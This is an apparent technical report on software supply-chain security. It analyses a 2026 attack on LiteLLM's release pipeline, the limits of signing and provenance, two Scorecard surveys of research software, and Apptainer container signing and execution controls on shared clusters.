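Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes the defences the developers added after March. They moved testing and releasing into separate repositories, adopted trusted publishing, signed their container images, and locked version tags on Docker Hub, a public container registry, so that they cannot be changed.

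*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's final account, traces the attack to a mistake unrelated to releases. On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents was published in one of the company's public repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

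The platform was an experiment in letting agents propose code changes on GitHub, so it needed a GitHub token. It held one that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, with full rights over every repository, instead of a limited token for a service account. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed two-factor authentication and does not ask for the second factor again when someone uses the token for a sensitive change.

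On 10 October the attacker used the master key and took the owner's token. The attacker then ran workflows in internal repositories to collect other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Reports from the first days, such as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), name the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server as the probable source of the tokens. These reports relied on the company's early updates, some of which Wang later corrected.

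LiteLLM's release workflow lives in a separate repository, `BerriAI/project-releaser`, and fetches the source code from another. The attacker first proposed an ordinary-looking edit to change where the workflow fetched the code from, but could not get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change without approval. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the workflow now took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen.

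The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, approves it. Earlier that week the developers had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and thinks the attacker used separate identities to leave a less conspicuous trail.

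| 21 October (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI freezes it |
| 13:51 | The images are gone from GitHub's registry |
| 14:20 | The images are gone from Docker Hub |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

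The images stayed up longest because it was early morning in California and the staff had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

The image tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, which are labels the publisher attaches to an image, all pointed to the malware. Preventing version tags from being moved protects people who request an old version, but the other three tags are supposed to move with every release. A script that had requested `main-stable` for months received the malicious image on 21 October, even though the script hadn't changed. If a researcher converted that image to a SIF file for a cluster, the file still contains the malware, whatever the tag points to now.

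Wiz, a cloud security company, put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. As in March, however, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Martin reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But within hours the attacker was using the stolen credentials to find out which AI models each Amazon account could run. Wiz links this to a known kind of fraud in which criminals run models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. A research group that keeps its cloud credits in such an account could lose them this way.

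### What the signatures recorded

LiteLLM did not yet use keyless signing for its images. Dholakia's instructions from the spring have users check each image against a single public key, and the September release notes for version 1.99.1 give the same key. A successful check did not show which source code or workflow had produced the image. Dholakia had planned to add SLSA provenance later, but it is unclear whether the developers had done so by October.

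Trusted publishing correctly established that the registered workflow uploaded the PyPI files. It is also unclear whether PyPI held an attestation for 1.107.0. If it did, the attestation would have relied on the identity token that GitHub gave the job. Such a token describes the repository that holds the workflow, but not the other repositories from which the workflow's commands download code.

| | Ordinary release | Version 1.107.0 | In GitHub's token |
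|---|---|---|---|
| Build service | GitHub Actions | GitHub Actions | Yes |
| Repository of the release workflow | `BerriAI/project-releaser` | `BerriAI/project-releaser` | Yes |
| Revision of that repository | One that the developers approved | The attacker's | Yes |
| Repository of the source code | `BerriAI/litellm` | `Berri-AI/litellm` | No |

KIberblick writes that the signature and origin therefore looked correct, and neither was forged. The available evidence traced the release back only to the release workflow, and the attacker had made the switch one step earlier.

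An SLSA record made with GitHub's standard tool would have left the same gap. The tool fills in the source from the same token, so it would have listed the release repository as the source. To close the gap, the build would also have had to record the repository and revision it fetched, in a part of the record that the attacker's altered workflow could not rewrite.

The gap arose partly because the developers had separated the release repository from the source repository to keep release credentials away from ordinary development. If the release workflow had stayed in the source repository, GitHub's token would have identified `BerriAI/litellm` and its revision, and the attacker would have had to alter that public repository or do without a matching token.

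### Which checks would have stopped the release

A verification policy specifies what evidence a user or installer requires before accepting a file. Several reasonable policies would have allowed version 1.107.0.

| What the policy demands | Version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| A valid signature from LiteLLM's key, for the images | Passes |
| An upload through PyPI's trusted publishing | Passes |
| A tag for the version in the official repository | Passes |
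| A certificate for LiteLLM's release workflow | Would have passed |
| Source code from `BerriAI/litellm` | Fails, if the build recorded its true source |
| Package files that match the official source code | Fails |
| A hash that the user recorded before 21 October | Fails |

The October attack differs most from the March one in the third row. In March, the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI and left no matching release on GitHub. Willison (2026) noticed the same absence a week later in an attack on Axios, a JavaScript package, and suggested it as a useful sign of a malicious release. In October, the official repository had a `v1.107.0` tag with clean code under it, so checking only for a tag would not have revealed the attack.

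The package did not match the tagged code. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the source archive on PyPI with the project's history. The tag pointed to a revision from 06:59 UTC, in which the version number was already 1.108.0. The archive matched a revision from 08:50, apart from five edited files. One of the five, the build settings file, had an extra line that made the build copy in a folder of the attacker's files. No public revision of LiteLLM contained that line or that folder.

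The other four edits each added a harmless line about the project's description, and Singh found the same edits in the genuine version 1.106.2. A rule requiring an exact match with the source would therefore have rejected good releases as well as the bad one, and people soon turn off a check that fails every week. For the rule to be usable, either the developers have to stop editing files during a release or someone has to keep a list of expected differences.

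The comparison was also easier because the ready-to-install packages contained three extra Python files, which anyone could find by listing the contents. If the attacker had hidden the stealer in LiteLLM's compiled parts, there would have been no extra file, and an outsider could have detected it only if the build had been reproducible.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends unpacking a package and comparing it with the tagged source. That check would have caught the malicious release in October. The guide also says that Mozilla.ai publishes its own package only through trusted publishing, so that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The October attack contradicts this. Under that arrangement, an attacker with a stolen account cannot upload to PyPI directly, but can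 use the release workflow to upload a malicious package if the account has permission to change the workflow.

Even a rule about the source repository would not stop an attacker who can change that repository. This attacker also had the owner's rights over `BerriAI/litellm` and could have put the malicious line there, in which case the build would have recorded the expected repository and a genuine revision. Anyone following the project could have read the change, but the attack on PyPI lasted less than two hours, so perhaps nobody would have looked in time. A policy that accepts only revisions approved by a reviewer outside the company would give better protection, but it may be hard to find someone to review a project that releases so often.

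The defenses in the last row of the table don't depend on trusting LiteLLM's pipeline. A lock file or image digest from before the attack, or a one-day cooldown on new releases, would have kept the old version in place.

### What signing costs maintainers and users

People have long had trouble with cryptographic signing. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, then the best-known program for the purpose, and most of them failed. PyPI accepted PGP signatures on packages for years. By the time Stufft (2023) announced their end in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, an audit had found that about 50,000 recent signatures came from 1,069 keys. About 30 per cent of the keys were not on the main public key servers, and nearly half of the rest could not be meaningfully verified, so many packages had signatures that nobody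 could use.

Sigstore removes the tasks that caused most of this trouble. Kalu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners for *Why Johnny Signs with Next-Generation Tools*, a usability study of Sigstore. They found that its components differed in maturity and that people often had difficulty fitting it into their existing systems. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in organisations that sign software, but they cannot show how a doctoral student with one small package would manage, or how often anyone checks the signatures.

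For a research group that already builds on GitHub Actions, trusted publishing is free and takes a few minutes to set up. It is much less convenient for a group that compiles GPU code on its own cluster, because PyPI accepts identity tokens only from certain hosted build services. The group would have to move its builds to one of them or keep uploading with a permanent token. Signing by hand with Sigstore permanently records the researcher's email address in a public log.

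Approval takes more time than signing. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 at the end of March to 1.107 on 21 October, which is a new minor version every eight or nine days, with patches in between. Each release needed the device in the office, and the developers dropped that requirement the week they wanted to release faster. The attacker could have removed the requirement with the owner's token, so their decision may not have changed the outcome. But it shows how a control that adds a few minutes to each release comes under pressure in a project that releases so often.

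Users who verify the signatures on LiteLLM's images have had to change their verification rule twice since the spring. The developers replaced the signing key on 23 October, two days after the attack, and LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains that every release since 15 November uses keyless signing. These releases include patches to older versions, such as 1.108.10, so users cannot tell from the order of the version numbers which rule applies. A cluster that rebuilds the image for its own machines needs another rule, because LiteLLM's signature does not cover the rebuilt copy. The guide advises these users to sign the copy with their own key or identity.

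This is too much to ask of each researcher for several hundred packages. A cluster's staff could do it once for everyone, on the mirror that users install from, but they would have to write a rule for each package that publishes usable evidence and decide how to handle the packages that publish none.

### Tracing and recovering from a bad release

The new defences made the attack harder. In October the attacker needed control of the release workflow, instead of just a token that a scanner could read, which had been enough to publish in March. According to Wang's later account, one owner's token could disable both the protection on the release repository and the approval rule. The controls were therefore less independent than LiteLLM suggested on the evening of the attack, when its update described the defeat of "multiple independent security controls". The signing process also failed because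 it depended on the same workflow.

Supporters of signing also value it for investigations. The certificate for a keyless signature records which run of which workflow signed a file, and at which revision. For version 1.107.0, that would have led investigators straight to the attacker's change in the release repository. The stored key that LiteLLM used in October provided no such information, but the developers still published the full chain of events within about two days, so signatures contributed little to the speed of this investigation.

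The signature did not reveal the attack either. PyTorchKR credits the first report to researchers at Upwind, a security company, who had analysed the package. Maintainers can watch a public log for signatures they did not expect, which helps when a stranger signs under their identity. Here the log entry would have looked like any other LiteLLM release. An alert would have reached the developers before five in the morning, and would have helped only if someone was awake and knew that no release was due.

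Keyless signing leaves no permanent key for an attacker to steal, but the same attack could still produce a valid signature. Users now check that the certificate identifies the release workflow's file and its main branch, so an attacker who could again change that file on that branch would get a certificate that passes the check. Users could catch the change by adding the approved revision of the release repository to their policy, but they would need to update the policy whenever the developers made a legitimate change.

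A signature also remains valid after the file is known to be malicious. If a cluster's mirror saved the October image and its signature, the image will still pass a check against the old key. The cluster's staff have to search for the digest that LiteLLM published, which identifies the bad image regardless of who signed it.

The false assurance of a valid signature is most dangerous when a program acts on it. A server that automatically installs any new release with a valid signature would have installed the malicious image within minutes, while one that ignored signatures and waited three days would have avoided it. Checking the signature is still worth the few seconds it takes, because it rules out copies that never went through LiteLLM's pipeline, but a valid signature is no reason to shorten the wait.

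LiteLLM's staff removed every member from the company's GitHub organisation except one account they were sure of, and began revoking all tokens for internal systems and suppliers. They advised anyone who had run version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected machine to assume the theft had succeeded and to replace every password and key the machine could reach.

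## Two surveys of supply-chain practice in research software

LiteLLM belongs to a company whose engineers could rebuild their release process after an attack, but much of the software on a research cluster comes from a university group or from one person who wrote it for a thesis. Two surveys, published in August 2025 and January 2026, examined how such projects protect their code and releases. Both used Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Scorecard inspects a project's public repository and scores it from 0 to 10.

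### How Scorecard calculates a score

Scorecard normally runs 18 checks, each looking for visible signs of one practice, such as a second person approving changes. Each check gives 0 to 10 points, and the overall score is a weighted average. OpenSSF gives a check a weight of 10 if it concerns a critical risk, 7.5 if the risk is high, 5 if medium and 2.5 if low.

A project that fails a check gets 0. If Scorecard finds nothing to judge, or an error stops it, it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average. The difference can change the total a lot. Suppose Scorecard ran only four checks on the small package that the student's research group publishes. The group gets 10 for safe build workflows (critical), 0 for code review (high) and 10 for having a licence (low). The fourth check, for signed releases (high), finds no release on GitHub. A month later the group puts its first release there,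 without a signature:

```
no release:         (10×10 + 7.5×0 + 2.5×10) / (10 + 7.5 + 2.5)                = 6.25
unsigned release:   (10×10 + 7.5×0 + 2.5×10 + 7.5×0) / (10 + 7.5 + 2.5 + 7.5)  = 4.55
```

The group works exactly as it did before, but its score has dropped by 1.7 points.

The signing check only searches a project's latest GitHub releases for file names with the usual signature endings, and OpenSSF notes in the documentation that it does not verify the signatures. It doesn't look at PyPI either, so the group could publish there with a valid attestation and get no credit. In January 2026 a contributor, AdamKorcz (2026), proposed code that would verify signatures and read PyPI's attestations.

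### Peer-reviewed software

*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, by Hegewald and Beyer of the University of Potsdam, covers 3,248 repositories. The researchers wanted projects whose developers had reason to care about quality, so they took most of the repositories from the *Journal of Open Source Software*. The journal has referees review the code and expects at least three months' work behind each submission. The remaining repositories came from a directory run by the Netherlands eScience Center.

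The mean score was 3.5, and 95 per cent of the projects scored between 1.35 and 5.65. OpenSSF recommends at least 7, according to Hegewald and Beyer. The results for individual checks are more informative:

| What the check looks for | Assessed projects that scored 0 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on GitHub releases | 97.4% | 0.20 |
| Restricted permissions for build workflows | 96.9% | 0.30 |
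| Rules protecting the main branch | 69.6% | 1.39 |
| Review of changes by a second person | 62.9% | 1.45 |
| Recent maintenance | 63.5% | 2.71 |
| No known unfixed vulnerabilities | 21.8% | 7.07 |

Scorecard could assess releases in only 14.04 per cent of the repositories, or about 456. Of these, 97.4 per cent scored zero for signing, which leaves about 12 projects with any signature file. This count is consistent with the mean score of 0.20. Signatures without provenance score about 8 points, and 12 projects with that score would give a mean of 0.21.

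The survey is good evidence that groups who publish files on GitHub almost never sign them there. It provides little evidence about whether the other 2,792 projects sign their software, because the check had nothing to examine for them. Many research projects publish through a registry such as PyPI instead of GitHub.

GitHub gives each workflow a token. If the token can write to the repository, a compromised tool in the workflow can use it to change the project's code. Scorecard could assess token permissions in 71.86 per cent of the repositories, and nearly all of those had failed to restrict the token in their workflow files. Some may be safer than this result suggests, because GitHub also has a setting that makes tokens read-only for a whole repository, which Scorecard can't detect.

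A branch is a line of development within a repository, and releases usually come from the main one. Only 27 per cent of the projects stopped people from deleting important branches or overwriting their history, and 15.1 per cent required another person's approval before a change went in. The code-review check covers roughly the last 30 changes and deducts 7 points out of 10 for a single unreviewed human change, or all 10 for several. Only 3.8 per cent of projects got full marks. A journal referee's reading of the code doesn't count towards this check, and it covers only the submitted version, so a later malicious change could still go in unread.

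The maintenance result partly reflects how research works. A project scores zero if its owners have archived it or left it inactive for 90 days, which may only mean that the group finished the program and moved on. OpenSSF's documentation acknowledges that some small programs need no regular maintenance. But a program that a cluster still runs every day needs someone to respond when a dependency turns out to have a flaw.

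### Who maintains the software

Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, used a broader, volunteer-curated list, the Research Software Encyclopedia. They had the language model GPT-5.1 read each project's description and classify who maintains it and how users get it. Of 6,966 entries, 28.4 per cent had an individual maintainer and 49.1 per cent reached users mainly through a package registry.

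Scorecard produced a result for 5,937 of the projects. Kalu and colleagues compared them with 2,575 repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects under common rules.

| Who maintains the project | Median score | Middle half of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation, for comparison | 3.9 | 3.3–5.1 |
| All research software | 2.9 | 2.5–3.6 |
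| A community or foundation | 3.6 | 3.2–4.5 |
| A research group or laboratory | 3.1 | 2.6–3.8 |
| A company | 3.0 | 2.6–3.8 |
| An institution, such as a university | 2.8 | 2.5–3.5 |
| An individual | 2.7 | 2.3–3.2 |

Software that a university or government laboratory maintains as an institution scored slightly below software from single research groups, so a well-known name on a repository does not indicate better practice. Community projects had the scores closest to those of Apache projects.

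Part of the gap between communities and individuals comes from the checks themselves. One check rewards code review, but someone who works alone has no colleague to approve her changes, and OpenSSF's documentation describes universal review as infeasible for projects with one active participant. Another check gives full marks only to projects with regular contributors from three organisations. A low score can therefore mean that a project is small, and doesn't show that its maintainer has been careless. Small size is still a real risk if the only maintainer loses her password or stops working on the project.

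Kalu and colleagues also counted the checks that Scorecard could not assess. The median share was 22 per cent for research software and 28 per cent for Apache, so missing evidence does not explain the lower research scores. Apache's median score is far below 7, and at least three quarters of its projects scored 5.1 or less.

### Why 3.5 and 2.9 are not comparable

The two surveys do not show that research software got worse between 2025 and 2026, or that peer review adds 0.6 points. The 3.5 is a mean and the 2.9 is a median. In the Potsdam data, a minority of high scores pulls the mean up, so the median is probably lower. The samples also differ, since one consists largely of peer-reviewed software and the other includes any software the encyclopedia's volunteers accepted.

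The projects also did not all go through the same checks. Hegewald and Beyer downloaded scores where OpenSSF had published them and ran Scorecard themselves for the rest. The published scores leave out three checks that take too many requests to GitHub. One of these looks for tools that propose dependency updates. The survey has a result for it in only 75.03 per cent of the repositories, so about a quarter of the total scores are probably based on fewer checks.

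Scorecard's scoring also changes between versions. Hegewald and Beyer cite an older study's averages of 4.82 for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 4.79 for PyPI, and warn that stricter scoring may account for some of the difference. Older versions gave a project full marks for token permissions if it had no workflows at all, while newer ones record that the check could not assess it.

### Does a low score mean danger?

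Researchers have tested Scorecard mainly against known vulnerabilities, with mixed results. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI. Its best model, which used the individual checks, explained 12 per cent of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities. Packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability for each extra point, probably because widely used packages tend to have both better practices and more people looking for flaws. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not compare them with packages that had none.

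Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, revisited the question using 146,951 npm repositories. They also counted open vulnerabilities in dependencies and compared projects of similar size, age and popularity. This time, higher Scorecard scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Part of this association may come from the score itself, because the total includes a check that deducts a point for each known vulnerability. The data also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether the good practices came first.

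*AgOSS* (2026), a study of agricultural open-source software, found almost no connection between scores and vulnerability counts. Its explanation is that maintainers control their own review rules, while most vulnerabilities come from the packages they depend on. A carefully run project with hundreds of dependencies can therefore have many more vulnerabilities than a careless one with few dependencies.

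All three studies count accidental flaws, not attacks. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malicious code was not in the official source repository, so a Scorecard scan of that repository during the attack would have found nothing unusual. Scorecard also cannot check whether an old master key still works, or whether maintainers use two-factor login, because GitHub keeps that private.

Some of the practices would still have made those attacks harder. One check looks for unpinned tools in build files, the kind of mistake LiteLLM's developers made with Trivy. In October, an approval rule blocked the attacker until they used the owner's token to switch it off. A low score is therefore a reason to ask how a project handles releases, but it is weak evidence that the project's software is dangerous.

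Kalu and colleagues draw a similarly modest conclusion. They call the scores partial indicators because Scorecard misses private workflows and an institution's own controls, and they used Apache for context, not to rank anyone. Hegewald and Beyer go further and call most research software inadequately protected. They acknowledge that Scorecard cannot detect some good practices and that the causes of the low scores are speculative until someone surveys the developers. Yet they conclude by blaming a lack of knowledge. Their data cannot establish this, since a group may know about code review but have nobody free to do it.

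### What the recommendations ask of a small group

Hegewald and Beyer recommend that research groups protect their branches, restrict workflow tokens and sign releases. They chose these measures by rating each Scorecard practice for risk and ease of adoption. They rated ease using their own judgement, and propose that later studies measure the actual effort.

Blocking branch deletions and overwritten history earns 3 of the 10 points for branch protection. It requires changing a few settings once and almost no work afterwards. Requiring review takes much more work because somebody has to read every change for the life of the project. In a group of two, work stops when one person is at a conference. Hegewald and Beyer recommend mandatory review only for projects with several contributors.

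To restrict the token, the group adds two lines near the top of each workflow file:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
```

Any job that writes, such as one that creates a release, then needs its own write permission and will fail until somebody adds it. Most of the work is running every workflow once and fixing the ones that break. This is probably the best use of a small group's afternoon, since it limits what a compromised build tool can do even if nobody outside the group checks anything.

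Signing takes more ongoing effort and is worthwhile only if users check the signatures. Hegewald and Beyer suggest attaching signatures to each GitHub release, either with GPG, a free program for PGP signatures, or with GitHub's own attestations. GPG requires a long-lived key, which a doctoral student has to hand on when she graduates, while GitHub's attestations need no such key. Neither method protects users who install the package from PyPI unless they compare it with the signed copy on GitHub. A group whose users rely on PyPI would do better to publish its attestations there, although this wouldn't raise its Scorecard result.

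Extra rules may also slow small projects down. Many research projects have smaller, older repositories with few contributors. Among repositories of this kind, Zahan and Williams found that those with higher scores took longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. They suspect the overhead of the security practices is the cause.

To avoid leaving everything to the developers, Hegewald and Beyer suggest that journals require a few practices before publication, GitHub make its default settings safer, and funders pay for long-term maintenance.

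### How a platform could use the scores

A shared platform that required a score of 7 would turn away nearly all the research projects in the Potsdam survey and most of Apache's. It would also encourage groups to do things just to raise their scores, such as attaching signature files that nobody verifies. OpenSSF warns against treating the results as requirements for every project, and notes that projects can reach the same total in different ways.

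Individual checks are more useful. Before staff install a program for everyone, they could use these checks to find out whether its owners have archived it, whether its workflows contain dangerous patterns and whether anyone reviews changes. If a project did badly, they could read it more closely or contact its maintainers. They would need to scan the dependencies separately, for the reason *AgOSS* gives. Running Scorecard takes one command and a GitHub access token, so the main requirement is time from someone who can interpret the results.

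Staff should also record "failed" and "could not be assessed" separately. A proposal for Scorecard's sixth version, which OpenSSF developers were discussing in 2026, would make this easier by adding the labels "pass", "fail" and "unknown" beside the numbers. If the result for signing is unknown, the next step is to check the registry where the project actually publishes. If a project fails the check on token permissions, the platform's research software engineers could send the group a corrected workflow file, which would take them less time than it would take a student doing it for the first time.

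## Containers on shared clusters: Apptainer signatures and the SOTERIA and SKA registries

Staff can inspect a program before they install it for everyone, but users usually put container images in their own home directories, and each image includes most of an operating system that the staff didn't choose. Most people outside research computing build and run images with Docker, but clusters mostly use Apptainer, which descends from Singularity, or the closely related SingularityCE, which the company Sylabs maintains. Both Apptainer and SingularityCE can check who signed an image. Some research organisations also run their own registries, where they can scan images and refuse to distribute unsafe ones.

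### Why clusters avoid Docker

Docker's standard installation starts containers through a background service that runs as root. A user who can start containers through this service can also mount directories of the host machine inside them. This is convenient on a laptop with one owner, but on a login node with fifty users, a student with access to the service could mount the machine's whole file system in a container where she is root, and read or change everyone's files.

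Apptainer's developers add that such a service is hard to coordinate with a scheduler. A scheduler enforces limits on memory and time by tracking the programs a job starts, but Docker's service starts the container outside the job.

Apptainer has no such service. It starts the container as an ordinary program under the student's account, so the scheduler can measure and stop it, and the usual file permissions apply. It normally keeps each image in a single file in the Singularity Image Format (SIF), which also reduces load on the cluster's shared file system. Starting Python can mean opening thousands of small files, and the compute node looks them up inside the SIF file instead of sending the file server a request for each one.

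### Attacks on the machine and attacks on the user

A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so code in a hostile image could exploit a kernel flaw to become root on the host. Apptainer blocks the easier ways to become root. It ignores setuid, the file permission that would let a program in the image run as root, and has the kernel block programs in the container from gaining new privileges. As a result, running `sudo` inside the container doesn't give a user any extra privileges.

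Until 2022, Apptainer relied on a setuid helper that ran as root while it set up each container, and a flaw in that helper could have given an attacker control of the whole machine. Since version 1.1.0, the default installation has instead used user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets a user appear to be root inside a container while remaining an ordinary user outside it.

The change moves the risk from the helper to the kernel. Apptainer's *User Namespaces & Fakeroot* reports that many kernel exploits have started from user namespaces. Almost all the recent ones also needed network namespaces, which give a container its own view of the network. Apptainer's developers therefore advise administrators to turn off network namespaces, which Apptainer's normal functions don't need. Users of Docker or Podman (a similar program without a root-owned service) then have to add an option to every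 command.

These measures don't protect the student from her own image. Apptainer's developers favour integration over isolation, so programs in a container can use the GPUs, the fast network, the shared file systems and normally her home directory. If her image contains the stealer from LiteLLM's October release, the stealer can read her SSH keys as easily as if she had installed the package with pip. The `--contain` option gives the container an empty temporary home directory, but she then has to list every directory the job needs, and the container can still use the network.

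### What a SIF signature covers

A signature can help her avoid such an image in the first place. Apptainer's *Signing and Verifying Containers* shows a typical signed SIF file, which contains five objects:

| Object | Contents | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recipe for the image | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Descriptive data | Yes |
| 4 | A compressed file system with all the programs and libraries | Yes |
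| 5 | The signature | |

To sign a SIF file, Apptainer computes a hash of each object, lists the hashes with some data about the file's layout, and signs the list with a private key. It stores the signature in the SIF file, so every copy includes it and nobody has to publish it separately. Other people can add signatures later, for example to record that a colleague has tested the image and that the cluster's staff have approved it. Each new signature changes the hash of the whole SIF file, so anyone recording that hash should wait until the last signature has been added.

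Apptainer signs containers with PGP keys by default. A research group can create a key pair with one command and upload the public key to a key server, which publishes it once the owner confirms their email address. Organisations that already manage the kind of certificates used by secure websites can sign with those instead.

The command `apptainer verify` recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and prints the signer's name and the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key. If the public key isn't on the student's computer, Apptainer fetches it from the key server and marks the result as remote. If the check succeeds, she knows the file is bit-for-bit identical to the one the key's holder signed. The command fails if someone signed only one object, such as the recipe, because the rest of the file could have changed.

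As with Sigstore, a valid signature is not enough, because anyone can create a key. The student also has to compare the key's fingerprint with one she got from the group another way, such as from its website or paper.

The signature also doesn't prove that the recipe in the file produced the programs in it, since the signer could have written any text as the recipe. Apptainer doesn't normally check signatures before it runs an image. It checks them automatically when it downloads from a Library API registry, but a fresh installation isn't connected to one. On most clusters, a signature therefore has an effect only if users remember to run the command that checks it.

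### From a moving tag to a signed file

Suppose the student wants to use a training image that another laboratory publishes on Docker Hub as `lab/trainer:stable`. The laboratory moves the `stable` tag to a new image with each release.

The image also has a digest. Docker images consist of layers, each holding some of the files, and a short document called a manifest lists the hashes of the layers and settings. The digest is the hash of the manifest. Changing any file in the image changes the hash of its layer, then the manifest, and then the digest. The student can ask for the image either way:

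```
docker://lab/trainer:stable             whatever the tag points to today
docker://lab/trainer@sha256:7c1e...     one exact image
```

To get from the tag to a signed file that her colleagues can use, she takes these steps:

1. She looks up the digest that the tag points to today. If the laboratory signs its images, she checks its signature on that digest with cosign.
2. She pulls the image by its digest, so the registry can't substitute another one.
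3. Apptainer unpacks the layers and writes their contents into a new SIF file.
4. She tests the SIF file and signs it with her own key.
5. She uploads it to a registry through an address that begins with `oras://`, which stores the file exactly as it is. Her colleagues download it and verify her signature.

The laboratory's evidence stops at step 3. Apptainer's *Support for Docker and OCI Containers* explains that pulling a Docker image is a build. Two pulls of the same image produce different SIF files because details such as the conversion date vary. The SIF file's hash therefore can't match the laboratory's digest, and the laboratory's signature doesn't cover the file. The recipe inside the SIF file records the address she pulled from, including the digest, but a colleague has to either trust that she changed nothing afterwards or convert the original image himself and compare the two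 file systems.

Many people skip the first step and pull the tag, so the recipe records only the tag. If malware turns up in one of the laboratory's releases, as it did under LiteLLM's `main-stable` tag, the student can't tell from the recipe whether her copy contains it. She would have to work it out from the file's date or contents.

A saved SIF file is also more dependable than a Docker address in a job script. Each time a job starts from a `docker://` address, Apptainer checks Docker Hub for changes to the image. Docker Hub limits anonymous requests, and several hundred jobs on one cluster can reach the limit together.

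Even a user's own signature no longer protects an image once it is unpacked into a directory. People do this to edit an image while they develop it, and early versions of Apptainer had to do it whenever they ran without the setuid helper. According to Apptainer's older security guide, files in the directory can then change, and nobody can verify the original signature against them. Current versions can read a SIF file directly without the helper.

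SingularityCE has a newer format, OCI-SIF, that keeps more of the original structure. OCI stands for Open Container Initiative, whose standards define the manifests and layers that Docker and most registries use. An OCI-SIF is a single file that holds a manifest, settings and layers. According to Sylabs' *Signing and Verifying Containers*, users have been able to sign the image inside this file in cosign's format since SingularityCE 4.3. If they add an option when they upload or download the image, the signature is transferred with it through an ordinary registry. An older SIF signature would be lost, because only the image inside the file is transferred.

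This works well for a group that publishes its images in the new format from the start, but it helps less with the laboratory's existing Docker image. SingularityCE can keep an image's separate layers, but its developers say it converts them to another compressed format. That changes the hashes, so the laboratory's original signature would not match the converted image. SingularityCE also signs with a long-lived key and can't record the signature in a public log. Anyone verifying the signature with a recent version of cosign must turn off the log check, which cosign warns is insecure.

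### Restricting which images may run

By default, Apptainer lets every user run any container. Administrators can change this with an Execution Control List, which sets rules for the SIF files in particular directories by the fingerprints of the keys that signed them. The list has three modes:

| Mode | Which images may run |
|---|---|
| `whitestrict` | Images that carry signatures from all the listed keys |
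| `whitelist` | Images that carry a signature from at least one listed key |
| `blacklist` | Images that carry no signature from a listed key |

The list is off until an administrator turns it on. The sample file that Debian ships with SingularityCE, *syecl.toml.example*, contains the line `activated = false`.

Turning the list on does little on a default Apptainer installation. Apptainer runs with the student's own permissions, so she can compile a second copy without the restrictions in her home directory. To enforce the list, administrators have to reinstall the setuid helper and stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. They also have to disable image types the list doesn't cover, such as unpacked directories, and import the accepted keys into a keyring that only root can change.

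Most of Apptainer's methods for building images without administrator rights depend on user namespaces, so researchers may have to build elsewhere if a cluster disables them, as they do at Lincoln Laboratory. The setuid helper also brings back the risk that Apptainer's developers wanted to remove. Many clusters already forbid user namespaces, according to Sylabs' *Security in SingularityCE*, so they have less to lose. Some consider the feature too risky, and others can't update their kernels freely.

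Even a properly enforced control list applies only to containers. The student can still use pip to install a malicious package that steals the same keys. A control list makes sense on a system where containers are the only way to bring in software, or for an account that always runs the same service. On an ordinary research cluster, where users compile their own programs, it takes a lot of work and covers only one of several ways to bring in software.

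### SOTERIA and its registry

SOTERIA, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, tried to give researchers a better place to store their container images. Its staff came from the Morgridge Institute in Madison, Wisconsin, and the University of Chicago. They offered US researchers and their collaborators space on OSG Hub, a registry that runs on the open-source program Harbor. OSG Hub belongs to the OSG Consortium, which pools computing capacity from many research institutions.

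Soteria ties every image to its uploader's ORCID, the identifier that researchers use for their publications. A newcomer with an ORCID gets one private project of 5 gigabytes for 30 days, according to Soteria's *Overview*. Soteria's *Researcher* lists the conditions for a larger allowance of three public and two private projects, with 100 gigabytes each, for two years at a time. Applicants need an email address at a US institution that receives federal research money. They also need evidence that they are active researchers, such as a current federal grant, or a staff page and a recent publication.

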